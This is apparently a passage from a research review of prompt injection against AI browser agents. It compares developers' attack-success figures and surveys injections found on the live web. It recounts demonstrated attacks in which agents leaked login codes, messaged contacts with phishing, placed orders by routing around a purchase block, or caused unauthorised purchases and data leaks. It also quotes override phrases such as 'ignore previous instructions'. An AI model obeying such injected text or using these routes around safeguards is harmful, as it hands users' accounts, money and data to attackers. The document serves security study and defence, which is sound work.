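OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, and the injection test uses the same family of automated attacks. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, which shows whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It doesn't mention doing this for the injection test, so the 99.79% may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red's methods.

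Test results can also mislead, depending on the type of injection tested. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Models have become very good at resisting these, and gmagazine reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's direct injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on the same model succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a browser agent.

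A benchmark from Gray Swan comes closest to a comparison between companies. It reuses attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. Anthropic published results for 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI published results for 1,810 attacks, and the rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

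Sol's two scores suggest that OpenAI's set was harder, so Opus 5's 2.0% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. Astra also ran with safeguards, while Opus 5 ran without them. Opus 5 failed about a tenth as often as Sol on one set, and Astra failed about a third as often as Sol on the other. Opus 5 is therefore probably more resistant than Astra, though a proper test would run both on the same attacks. Both sets also mix coding and other tools with computer use.

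OpenAI ran one browsing test that resembles a prompt injection, although it reports the result under communication between agents. The agent had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence of how Sol would behave on ordinary websites. The test does show that a model with good scores on other injection tests could still follow instructions from strangers.

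Another table in the Astra card reports the agent's own unapproved actions. OpenAI gave its models tasks in workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI attributes these outcomes to the difficulty of the tasks and doesn't describe any planted commands, so the percentages are not attack success rates, and a defence against injections might not reduce them.

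Google has published less on this. Parker's account of Chrome's defences describes how they work and how Google tests them, but gives no attack success rate. Anthropic's chart of the Gray Swan results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its score isn't comparable because people had used that model to develop the attacks. When VentureBeat reported on Opus 4.6, it described Anthropic as the only developer publishing figures. OpenAI has since published more, but still no separate attack success rate for browser agents to compare with Anthropic's.

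### Willison's objection

Willison (2025) responded in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* on the day Anthropic announced the pilot. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of a browser extension with an agent to be fatally flawed. In his response, he praised the company's openness about the risks but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining how releasing such a product could be a good idea without protection that works every time. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks, as any defence that depends on their approval requires.

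He was right about the 11.2% rate, which means that an attacker who got nine agents to read a malicious email could expect about one of them to obey it. Anthropic evidently agreed that the rate was too high for a general release, since it limited the pilot to a small group and said it wanted to get the rate much closer to zero first.

The later results weaken his prediction that nobody could build such a product safely. Attacks by professionals succeeded 0% of the time, compared with the earlier rate of 11.2%, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 appears to have been measured on a single set of attacks. If he objected to a failure rate of about one in nine, Anthropic has answered that objection for the attacks it knows about.

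Willison's demand for complete reliability is harder to meet, and no test could show that anyone has met it. The history of Opus 4.5 supports his caution. People who installed the extension in November 2025 read that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. On the stronger attacks, the same model with the best safeguards of that time failed 16.7% of the time, which is worse than the rate he had called catastrophic. Differences in settings and counting may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The 0% for Opus 5 could look just as optimistic once attackers have had a year to work on auto mode.

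Whether complete reliability is the right standard depends partly on what the agent can do. An agent that drafts replies for the user to send could be worth having despite a small failure rate, because the user sees each reply before sending it. The same failure rate might be intolerable in an agent that can transfer money by itself.

### Private attacks and chosen budgets

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Anthropic keeps its browser attacks private, and OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red. Published attacks would help criminals and could end up in later models' training data, which would make the test useless. Still, a developer that chooses the attacks, runs the test and grades the results has many opportunities to favor its product without meaning to.

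The number of attempts an attacker gets is one of those choices. Anthropic's attackers had 100 attempts per environment in November 2025 and 10 in the newer browser test, while Shade had 200 per scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for the model for which Anthropic advertised an attack success rate of about 1%. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. Gray Swan used different attacks from Anthropic's, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of the risk.

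Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests make attacks easier than they would be in practice, because a real attacker doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection. This is a fair point about attacks on a single company, but it is less convincing for a product that anyone can install and practise attacking.

Competitions test models against attackers whom the developer doesn't control. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers attacked several models for prizes, without knowing which was which. Four of the 12 scenarios involved browsers. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card's results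 for Opus 5 include no live attacks by outside experts.

The American government was also involved in the larger competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues. NIST, the American standards agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on the resulting paper. These contests are the closest there is to an independent check on the developers' figures, but they test only trained resistance, not content screening or action checks. The larger one was meant to run without the developers' filters, and Anthropic ran Claude without probes or other product safeguards in the contest for Opus 4.8. The 0% for Opus 5 depends on those safeguards and is Anthropic's own measurement.

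## Prompt injections found on the live web

The injections people have put on real websites are mostly cruder than the attacks Anthropic's red-teamers wrote for a test, and many are jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away. Real injections are hard to count because a search for typical phrases also finds tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

### How many pages contain an injection

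Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches to remove pages that only discussed prompt injection. Of 20,350 candidate pages, 9,676 contained a real injection, about one for every 124,000 addresses searched. The true rate is probably higher, because the search would miss injections that used none of the phrases.

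The 9,676 pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites), because one operator often puts the same text on every page. Operators planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical information sent along with a page that people normally never see.

### Pages that a browser agent read

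Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, which are often the ones people want an agent to handle. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, worked from pages that a browser agent in public use had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Several of them work at Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, and others at Purdue University. They narrowed the pages down in stages:

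| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Collect pages that the agent's injection classifier flagged, plus a daily sample of pages that matched one of 25 text patterns | 1,152,315 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Ask three AI models, twice each, whether the page contains an injection, and keep it if at least four of the six votes say yes | 58,036 |
| Rewrite the page to remove private details, and review the result | 48,092 |
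| Check that the injection appears in the page's code, a simplified text version, the accessibility tree and a screenshot | 33,561 |
| Make final checks on quality and privacy | 32,187 |

To pass the vote, a page had to contain an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task, even if it would not have worked. The researchers kept the wording of each injection and made a second copy of the page without the injection. They added 6,488 pairs from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, for a total of 38,675.

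The 58,036 confirmed pages are 5.3% of the candidates left after duplicates were removed. That share can't be applied to ordinary browsing, because a page became a candidate only if it already looked suspicious. The share for ordinary browsing depends on the total number of pages the agent read, which Chen and colleagues don't give. The confirmed pages would be about one in 17,000 if the agent read a billion pages, or about one in 172,000 if it read ten billion.

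The 5.3% is more informative about screening. The agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and even if these included every confirmed page, only about a tenth of the flags were correct according to the three models' classifications.

### Pranks, promotion and fraud

Google also searched Common Crawl, using text patterns, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. Many of the injections it found were harmless pranks, such as invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a blog that told AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Instructions to produce irrelevant output were the most common type in Unit 42's 2026 report, at 28.6% of detections.

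Other site owners want to keep AI systems out or find out when one has visited. Khodayari and colleagues, who also used results from two search engines for internet servers, counted 15,387 injections, including about 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 meant to expose AI visitors. One site that Google found lured agents to a page that never finished loading.

Search manipulation is more commercial. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 1,500 attempts to improve somebody's reputation or ranking. Unit 42 describes a spa in Costa Rica that wanted only positive reviews, which could give a user biased advice. It also describes a site that impersonated a betting company and called itself the only trusted source, which could lead a user to a scam.

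Unit 42 also reported what it believes is the first real-world injection against an automated advertising reviewer. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Some of the injected text had a font size of zero, some was in other languages, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a reviewer in use.

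### Attempts to take money or data

Some injections attempt theft. Unit 42 found pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, make a donation or buy running shoes. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also reports attempts to steal API keys, the codes that give programs access to paid services. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one example it published was a site owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but thought them unlikely to succeed.

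*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more organised attempt that the security company Zscaler documented. The attackers built fake documentation for a piece of software and pushed it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, and to explain how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the attackers to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites.

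The injections in the Perplexity and Purdue collection have more serious goals than those found in these public searches. Chen and colleagues classed 43% of them as attempts to cause an unauthorised action, 34% as attempts to disrupt the task and 18% as attempts to extract data. These figures include the older BrowseSafe pairs. The labels are based on the instructions in the text, so an amateur's experiment and a criminal's attack could fall into the same class.

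### Where they sit and how they persuade

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments in the code. In the collection by Chen and colleagues, only 1.5% were classed as hidden text, while 29% were in ordinary paragraphs, 26% in users' posts, 22% in shared documents and 9% in emails or other messages. Part of this difference is probably because Chen and colleagues required every injection to show up in a screenshot. If one didn't, they tried moving it elsewhere on the page, and discarded the example if that failed.

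Most injections are barely disguised. Chen and colleagues labelled 96% as explicit in style. The most common methods were giving the agent a new role (25%) and leading it through several stages (22%). The classic order to ignore previous instructions accounted for 11%. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of its cases as social engineering, but its definition includes crude claims of authority such as "god mode".

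These collections contain few attacks like the office scams that OpenAI considers most effective, perhaps because criminals seldom write them, but also because the searches looked for suspicious wording. All of the searches could easily have missed pages like AdaptiveVPI's fake sign-in notices.

### Signs of growth

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. A comparison of two dates three months apart is also weak evidence of a trend.

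Chen and colleagues counted 13,500 distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 and between about 3,800 and 7,400 in each quarter since. These totals don't show whether injections are becoming more or less common, because they depend partly on how many pages the researchers sampled. New kinds did keep appearing. Of the 614 combinations of method, placement and goal that the researchers counted, 133 first appeared in 2026.

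According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

### Replaying and adapting real injections

Injections copied straight from the web rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues tested them on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

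Chen and colleagues tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks, in a sandbox with working tools and invented private data. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, one model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, changing its wording, formatting or position but not the user's task or the rest of the page. This continued until a separate check confirmed that the attack had succeeded, or until 64 attempts had failed.

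| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
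| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The average after adaptation was 78.79%. In most of the tasks behind that figure, the attacker only had to change the agent's answer, which is usually less serious than making it delete a file or send a message. The attacker could also read a record of each failed attempt. The tests didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, or the safeguards in products such as Claude in Chrome.

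In Anthropic's harder browser test, 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. This can be compatible with the model's 30.66% result, because 64 independent attempts at 0.93% each would give a 45% chance of at least one success.

As a rough estimate from the field data, if one page in 124,000 contained an unadapted injection and 4% of those injections succeeded, an agent would obey one about every 3.1 million pages. Agents don't visit pages at random, so the real rate could be very different, and a single skilled attacker who adapted an injection to a popular agent could raise it quickly.

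### Detecting real injections

Chen and colleagues asked 16 models whether each page contained an injection and ranked the models by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 91 in each of the three text formats, but it wrongly flagged between 13.82% and 15.10% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged under 5% of harmless pages but missed more attacks. On pages supplied as code, the published scores imply that Astra caught about 97% of injections and Opus about 80%.

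If there is one injection per 124,000 pages, Astra's false-alarm rate would mean more than 17,000 false alarms for every page with a real injection. Ordinary pages might trigger fewer, because the harmless pages in this test were copies of attacked pages and may have resembled attacks in other ways.

The researchers also trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on the matched pairs. If $f(x^+)$ is the detector's score for the attacked page and $f(x^-)$ its score for the clean copy, the training adds a penalty of

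$\text{Softplus}(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-))$

to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The extra penalty is large when the attacked page doesn't outscore its copy by at least the margin $m$. The two pages otherwise match, so the detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

The text detector scored between 93 and 98, with false-positive rates of 1.35% to 7.40%, at about 1% of the cost of the cheapest leading model. It had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on pages from the same collection. When placed in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but attackers who adapted their injections over 64 attempts still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks. The agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

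A model can also recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues compared each model's verdict on a page with its behaviour during a task there. The 15 models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of those cases the same model had flagged the page in the separate test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and Astra did so on 1.59%.

The researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone, as following it. They also told the agents to finish the whole task without asking for confirmation. That helps explain why Sonnet 5 followed so many injections when only 2.05% of the originals reached their goal. Still, a model that can spot an attack when asked evidently doesn't always do so while working on a task, which is a reason to run detection as a separate step.

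### No confirmed loss to a real user

None of this evidence documents a real user who lost money or data to an injection on a web page. Chen and colleagues show that a working agent read tens of thousands of pages with injections, but they don't report whether it obeyed any. Google and Unit 42 classify attacks by what the injected text tells an agent to do, and they identify no victims.

Claims of losses from the fake licence-key campaign don't establish that a member of the public lost anything. Rescana, a security company, refers to "confirmed cryptocurrency payments" to attackers. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Both rely on Zscaler's research, and the payments that Mascellino describes came from Zscaler's own agent in a sandbox, where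 4 of 26 models paid.

### What the field data miss

The lack of a confirmed victim is weak evidence that there are none, because a user may never notice a successful attack. In the tests with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks changed files, messages or other data, and in 182 of those the agent also finished the user's task. A user who did notice a strange payment might blame a stolen card.

Searches of the public web also miss private email and documents, where an attacker can choose the victim. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) warns that injections can reach Google's office software through the data it draws on, possibly without any direct input from the user. Chen and colleagues have some evidence here, including 651 email pages and 5,342 shared documents, but it comes from one agent's users and covers only what the filters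 caught.

Nearly all of these collectors also have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious. Google and Perplexity offer browsers with agents and have reason to reassure their users, though Perplexity's researchers also present their own detector. Khodayari and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and research institutes, have less at stake, but they could count only what appears on public pages. The companies that run the agents can more easily find victims, because they can compare the pages an agent read with what it did next.

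## Security researchers' attacks on released browser agents

A planted instruction on a public website shows only that somebody tried to redirect an agent. Security researchers attack released products to learn what an agent would do. Since July 2025, they have made browser agents hand over accounts, message a user's contacts and place an order on Amazon. Each demonstration proves that a real product had a weakness at a particular time, but none measures how often an attack would work.

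### Comet and a comment on Reddit

In the summer of 2025, Brave was building its own browser agent and examined other companies' products for comparison, including Perplexity's Comet. Brave's researchers found that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. A user who was signed in to Gmail asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and a comment on the page contained hidden instructions. With no further action from the user, Comet found the user's email address, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in Gmail and posted both the address and the code in a public reply.

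Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. It also gave the agent far more access than the task needed, such as the ability to open Gmail while summarising a Reddit page. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that a user can't enter the riskier mode by accident.

Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave's report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested again and added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. In October, Brave described another attack on Comet that used screenshots, and one on Fellou, a smaller AI browser. Willison (2025) wrote that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed the problem.

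### The first days of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, and demonstrations of prompt injection appeared within hours. CyberGuy's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* describes some in which a few words in a Google Doc changed the browser's behaviour. Futurism reported one that made the AI output "Trust No AI". These demonstrations were harmless and showed only that text in a document could steer the model.

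*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a more serious clipboard attack, in which buttons on a web page replaced whatever the user had copied with a malicious link. If the agent clicked one, the user might later paste the link and end up on a phishing site. A check on the agent's actions could easily miss this, because the agent only clicks a button and the harm comes later.

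Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He said the company had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks. Willison wanted a detailed explanation of these defences, and thought the main one seemed to be expecting users to watch everything the agent did. Sahib has since claimed in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas.

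### Zenity's attacks on five products

Michael Bargury and Stav Cohen of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented a much broader study at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, Zenity found more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The injections arrived in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, and the victim only had to ask the agent to do an ordinary task.

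Zenity calls its main technique "intent collision". The attacker presents the harmful task as part of what the user wants, so the agent treats both as one task. Nasr and colleagues had used a similar approach against published defences.

In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. A planted comment led the agent to the attacker's website, and from there to WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in. Atlas then sent every contact a phishing message asking them to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption.

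Atlas had several safeguards against prompt injection, including classifiers and an instruction to confirm with the user before sending a message. They all relied on a model's judgement, and Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* reports that the researchers bypassed all of them.

A limit written into Atlas's code did better. In another demonstration, the agent put goods in an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address, but the code blocked it from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this block and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. OpenAI needed to prevent the purchase itself, but had blocked only one way of making it.

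The table gives examples from each product, drawn mainly from accounts by SC Media and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

| Product | What Zenity made the agent do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Message every WhatsApp contact, order goods on Amazon, make private code on GitHub public | OpenAI acknowledged the risk and says it has strengthened its protections |
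| Claude in Chrome | Send phishing emails, copy an inbox, share Google Drive files, help an attacker into Slack and X accounts | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative" |
| Comet | Take over a 1Password account, give an attacker control of the whole computer | Perplexity fixed the flaw that exposed the computer |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a website that ran malware in the background | Microsoft didn't fix every reported flaw |
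| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers that the user rented from Amazon | Google fixed every reported flaw and paid a $1,000 reward |

The damage depended on what each company let its agent access. Bargury (2026) notes in *PleaseFix* that Comet could open files on the user's computer and Claude could run scripts on any website, and he calls these "design choices, not vulnerabilities". In all five products, a malicious site could also fill the browser's history with pages the user had never chosen to visit, and the agent might later include them in a summary of the user's browsing.

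### Fixes and disputes

Perplexity needed more than one attempt to fix Comet. According to Particle's *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, Zenity reported its findings in October 2025 and got around a fix in January 2026, and Perplexity issued another patch in February. 1Password also published an advisory and gave users more ways to protect their vaults. The attack on a vault worked only if the user had installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked.

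Anthropic received Zenity's reports in December 2025 and January 2026. Marking a report "Informative" usually means that a company finds it useful but doesn't think it requires a fix. SecurityWeek described the Claude and Atlas findings as still unpatched in August. The companies other than Google told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing.

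OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's January report in February, and later said that updates earlier in the year had strengthened Atlas and now also protected browsing in the ChatGPT app. Zenity Labs says there is no patch, because an agent that reads web pages and acts on them will always give attackers this opportunity. Both statements could be true, since an update might stop the WhatsApp attack, or make it fail more often, without preventing a different one.

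A flaw in ordinary code is easier to fix than a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Patches "ShadowPrompt" Vulnerability in Claude Chrome Extension* describes a code flaw that involved a third-party component from Arkose Labs on one of Anthropic's subdomains. Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the main claude.ai domain. An engineer can verify that rule by checking where each message comes from, but there is no equivalent rule for which sentences on a page a model may obey.

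Other researchers have also had mixed responses from developers. LayerX, a security company, built a web page disguised as a game that led agents to give up a user's credentials. The attack worked on six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, though the user first had to ask the agent to play. When Harper wrote about it in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, only OpenAI had fixed the problem. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes data theft from several products but doesn't name them because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so users can't tell that the findings apply to them.

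### Why Chrome with Gemini did best

In SC Media's view, Chrome with Gemini was the only product that came out of the Black Hat talk looking good. Zenity's researchers couldn't make it interfere with files on the user's computer, and they got it to open a malicious address only by disguising the address. Chrome's restriction on addresses written by the model probably contributed to that difficulty. Google was also the only company to fix everything that Zenity reported.

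But Zenity itself calls Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". It appears to be judging OpenAI's built-in protections. Atlas blocked access to services running on the user's own computer, for example, while Bargury lists such access as a weakness of Gemini and Edge. SC Media instead emphasised what the attacks achieved and how the companies responded. Neither assessment includes success rates for the same attacks on every product, so they don't establish which browser was safest.

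### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

In most of Zenity's demonstrations, text from one website caused an action on another, which the same-origin policy normally makes difficult. An older attack called cross-site request forgery helps explain why the policy fails here. In this attack, a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, where the victim is signed in. Many sites defend against this by putting a secret value in each form. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the value, so the forged request lacks it and the bank rejects the request.

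A browser agent that follows an injected instruction to make a payment doesn't need to forge a request. It can open the bank's real form, which already contains the secret value, fill in the details and click the button. The bank receives a valid request from a signed-in customer.

If an agent can read and act on $n$ sites, a successful injection could in principle move data from any one of them to any other. That makes $n(n-1)$ possible routes, or 90 for ten sites. The same-origin policy normally blocks a page's own code from using these routes, unless a site chooses to share its data.

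Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested released browser agents and found that four of them (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read embedded pages from other sites and type into a page. A successful injection could therefore use them to steal data.

The researchers carried out such a theft only on Atlas, where an outer page stole content from a page embedded in it, and an embedded page stole content from the page around it, as a malicious advert might steal from a webmail service. In their basic injection test, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Those refusals are weak evidence of safety because the researchers were studying the browsers' design and didn't try to develop stronger injections.

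Some agents had other risky abilities. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that appeared on screen as dots. Claude could also run code on any page, including a page embedded from another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this by asking Claude to do it, without using a prompt injection.

An agent's memory can also carry information between sites. Near the end of the study, Comet drew on several test pages to correctly list the animals that a fictional Alice had said she liked. A false statement on one site could therefore turn up in an answer about another. For example, an agent might recognise a fake bank website as phishing and still store its phone number. If the user later asked for the bank's number, the agent might give the fake one, even without any prompt injection.

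Brave's Leo, Edge and Firefox gave their assistants less power in these tests. Firefox's assistant received only text that the browser copied from the page when the user clicked a summary button. A malicious page could still distort the summary, but the assistant apparently had no way to act on a website. It also couldn't do most of the things that people want from a browser agent. (Zenity later attacked Edge successfully, so its safer result here applies only to the version and abilities tested in early 2026.)

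Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the study. OpenAI declined the report, saying it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The University of Washington says that Perplexity also declined it, and that Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI was right that the report lacked a full injection, but the researchers were studying how much damage an injection could do once it succeeded. By then, OpenAI had received Zenity's report of working injections against the same browser.

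### Attacks designed for people

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* is more systematic. Its researchers argue that earlier security research on these browsers considered only indirect prompt injection and neglected the tricks that criminals developed for people. They list 20 attacks of both kinds and built 18 of them. They found that 10 familiar web threats could return, often in a more dangerous form, once untrusted page content could influence an agent.

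The researchers also reproduced 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies, which suggests that the problem doesn't come from one company's mistakes. They describe the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish a step in its task from a trap.

These attacks may get past defences that look for suspicious text, because a fake login page written for people needn't contain the commands to an AI that a detector is trained to spot. AdaptiveVPI's fake website notices exposed the same weakness. Zenity also named its own class of attacks, PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to run malicious code as a repair.

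Starting from a list of threats makes it easier to see which kinds of attack researchers have tried and which they have missed. The researchers could build 18 kinds of working attack, but that isn't a success rate of 18 in 20, because it doesn't measure how likely any of them is to succeed.

### How these results fit with developers' near-zero rates

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test with every safeguard on, yet Zenity used Anthropic's browser extension to take over accounts. The results differ partly because Zenity reported its Claude findings months before Anthropic released Opus 5. If Zenity's agent ran on Opus 4.5, a recent model at the time, its success is unsurprising, since about one in six of the red-teamers' attacks later succeeded against that model with the safeguards of late 2025.

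Developers calculate their rates from failed attacks as well as successful ones, whereas a security researcher can revise an attack until it works and then publish that version. Zenity Labs describes some of its failed attacks but doesn't count them, so readers can't calculate a rate from its account.

Someone who keeps trying may therefore still demonstrate a successful attack even when the attack success rate is very low, though Zenity's older results don't show that its attacks would work on Opus 5. Researchers can also look for attack routes that a developer's test doesn't cover. For example, Atlas would have gotten a perfect score on a test that checked only whether it clicked the purchase button, even though Rufus placed the order.

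Many of the people who publish these demonstrations have a commercial interest in them. Zenity (2026) announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its talk, and its account of the conference ends with an invitation to book a product demo. Brave competes with Perplexity. The university researchers had less at stake, although Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers they tested, partly funded their work through gifts. Developers testing their own agents have the opposite incentive.

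A company's commercial interest can influence which products it attacks and how alarming it makes the results sound, but a working attack is still real. The findings about Comet and Chrome are the best confirmed, because a vendor's decision to fix a flaw is good evidence that the flaw existed. OpenAI's acknowledgement supports the Atlas findings, while Anthropic's "informative" label doesn't show how serious it thought the Claude attacks were.

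## Limits developers place on early releases

The features a company leaves out of an agent's early release are evidence of how it judged the risk at the time. This evidence is imperfect, since a company may also hold back a feature because it isn't ready, or restore one because customers want it. The company's published reasons help to tell these cases apart.

### Anthropic's computer-use beta

Anthropic released its first computer-use model as a public beta in October 2024. It had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The released model had no such restriction, as Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* pointed out at the time. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, a guide for developers, recommended four precautions instead:

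- Run the model in a dedicated virtual machine or container (an isolated environment on a computer) with few privileges, to prevent accidents and attacks on the system.
- Keep sensitive data such as login details away from it, to prevent theft.
- Let it reach only a list of approved websites, to reduce its exposure to malicious content.
- Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as payments, and anything that needs consent, such as accepting terms of service.

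These precautions guard against the agent's own mistakes as well as prompt injection. Anthropic also warned that Claude would sometimes obey injections and asked developers to tell users about the risks and get their consent.

Anthropic couldn't enforce most of these precautions, because the developer's own program carried out the model's clicks. The developer decided whether to isolate the machine or ask for confirmation before a payment. Anthropic did supply a sample program that ran in a container, and it directly restricted Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social media. With an American election two weeks away, it also steered the model away from registering web domains or using government websites. These limits on the model were aimed mainly at misuse by users.

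Anthropic justified the release by citing the low risk it saw in its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels and requires stricter safeguards at higher levels. The new model was still at level 2, so existing safeguards were enough. Models at level 3 or 4 could pose catastrophic risks, and Anthropic expected that computer use might add to those risks. It therefore preferred to introduce the skill early and deal with problems "before the stakes are too high". It also argued that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has.

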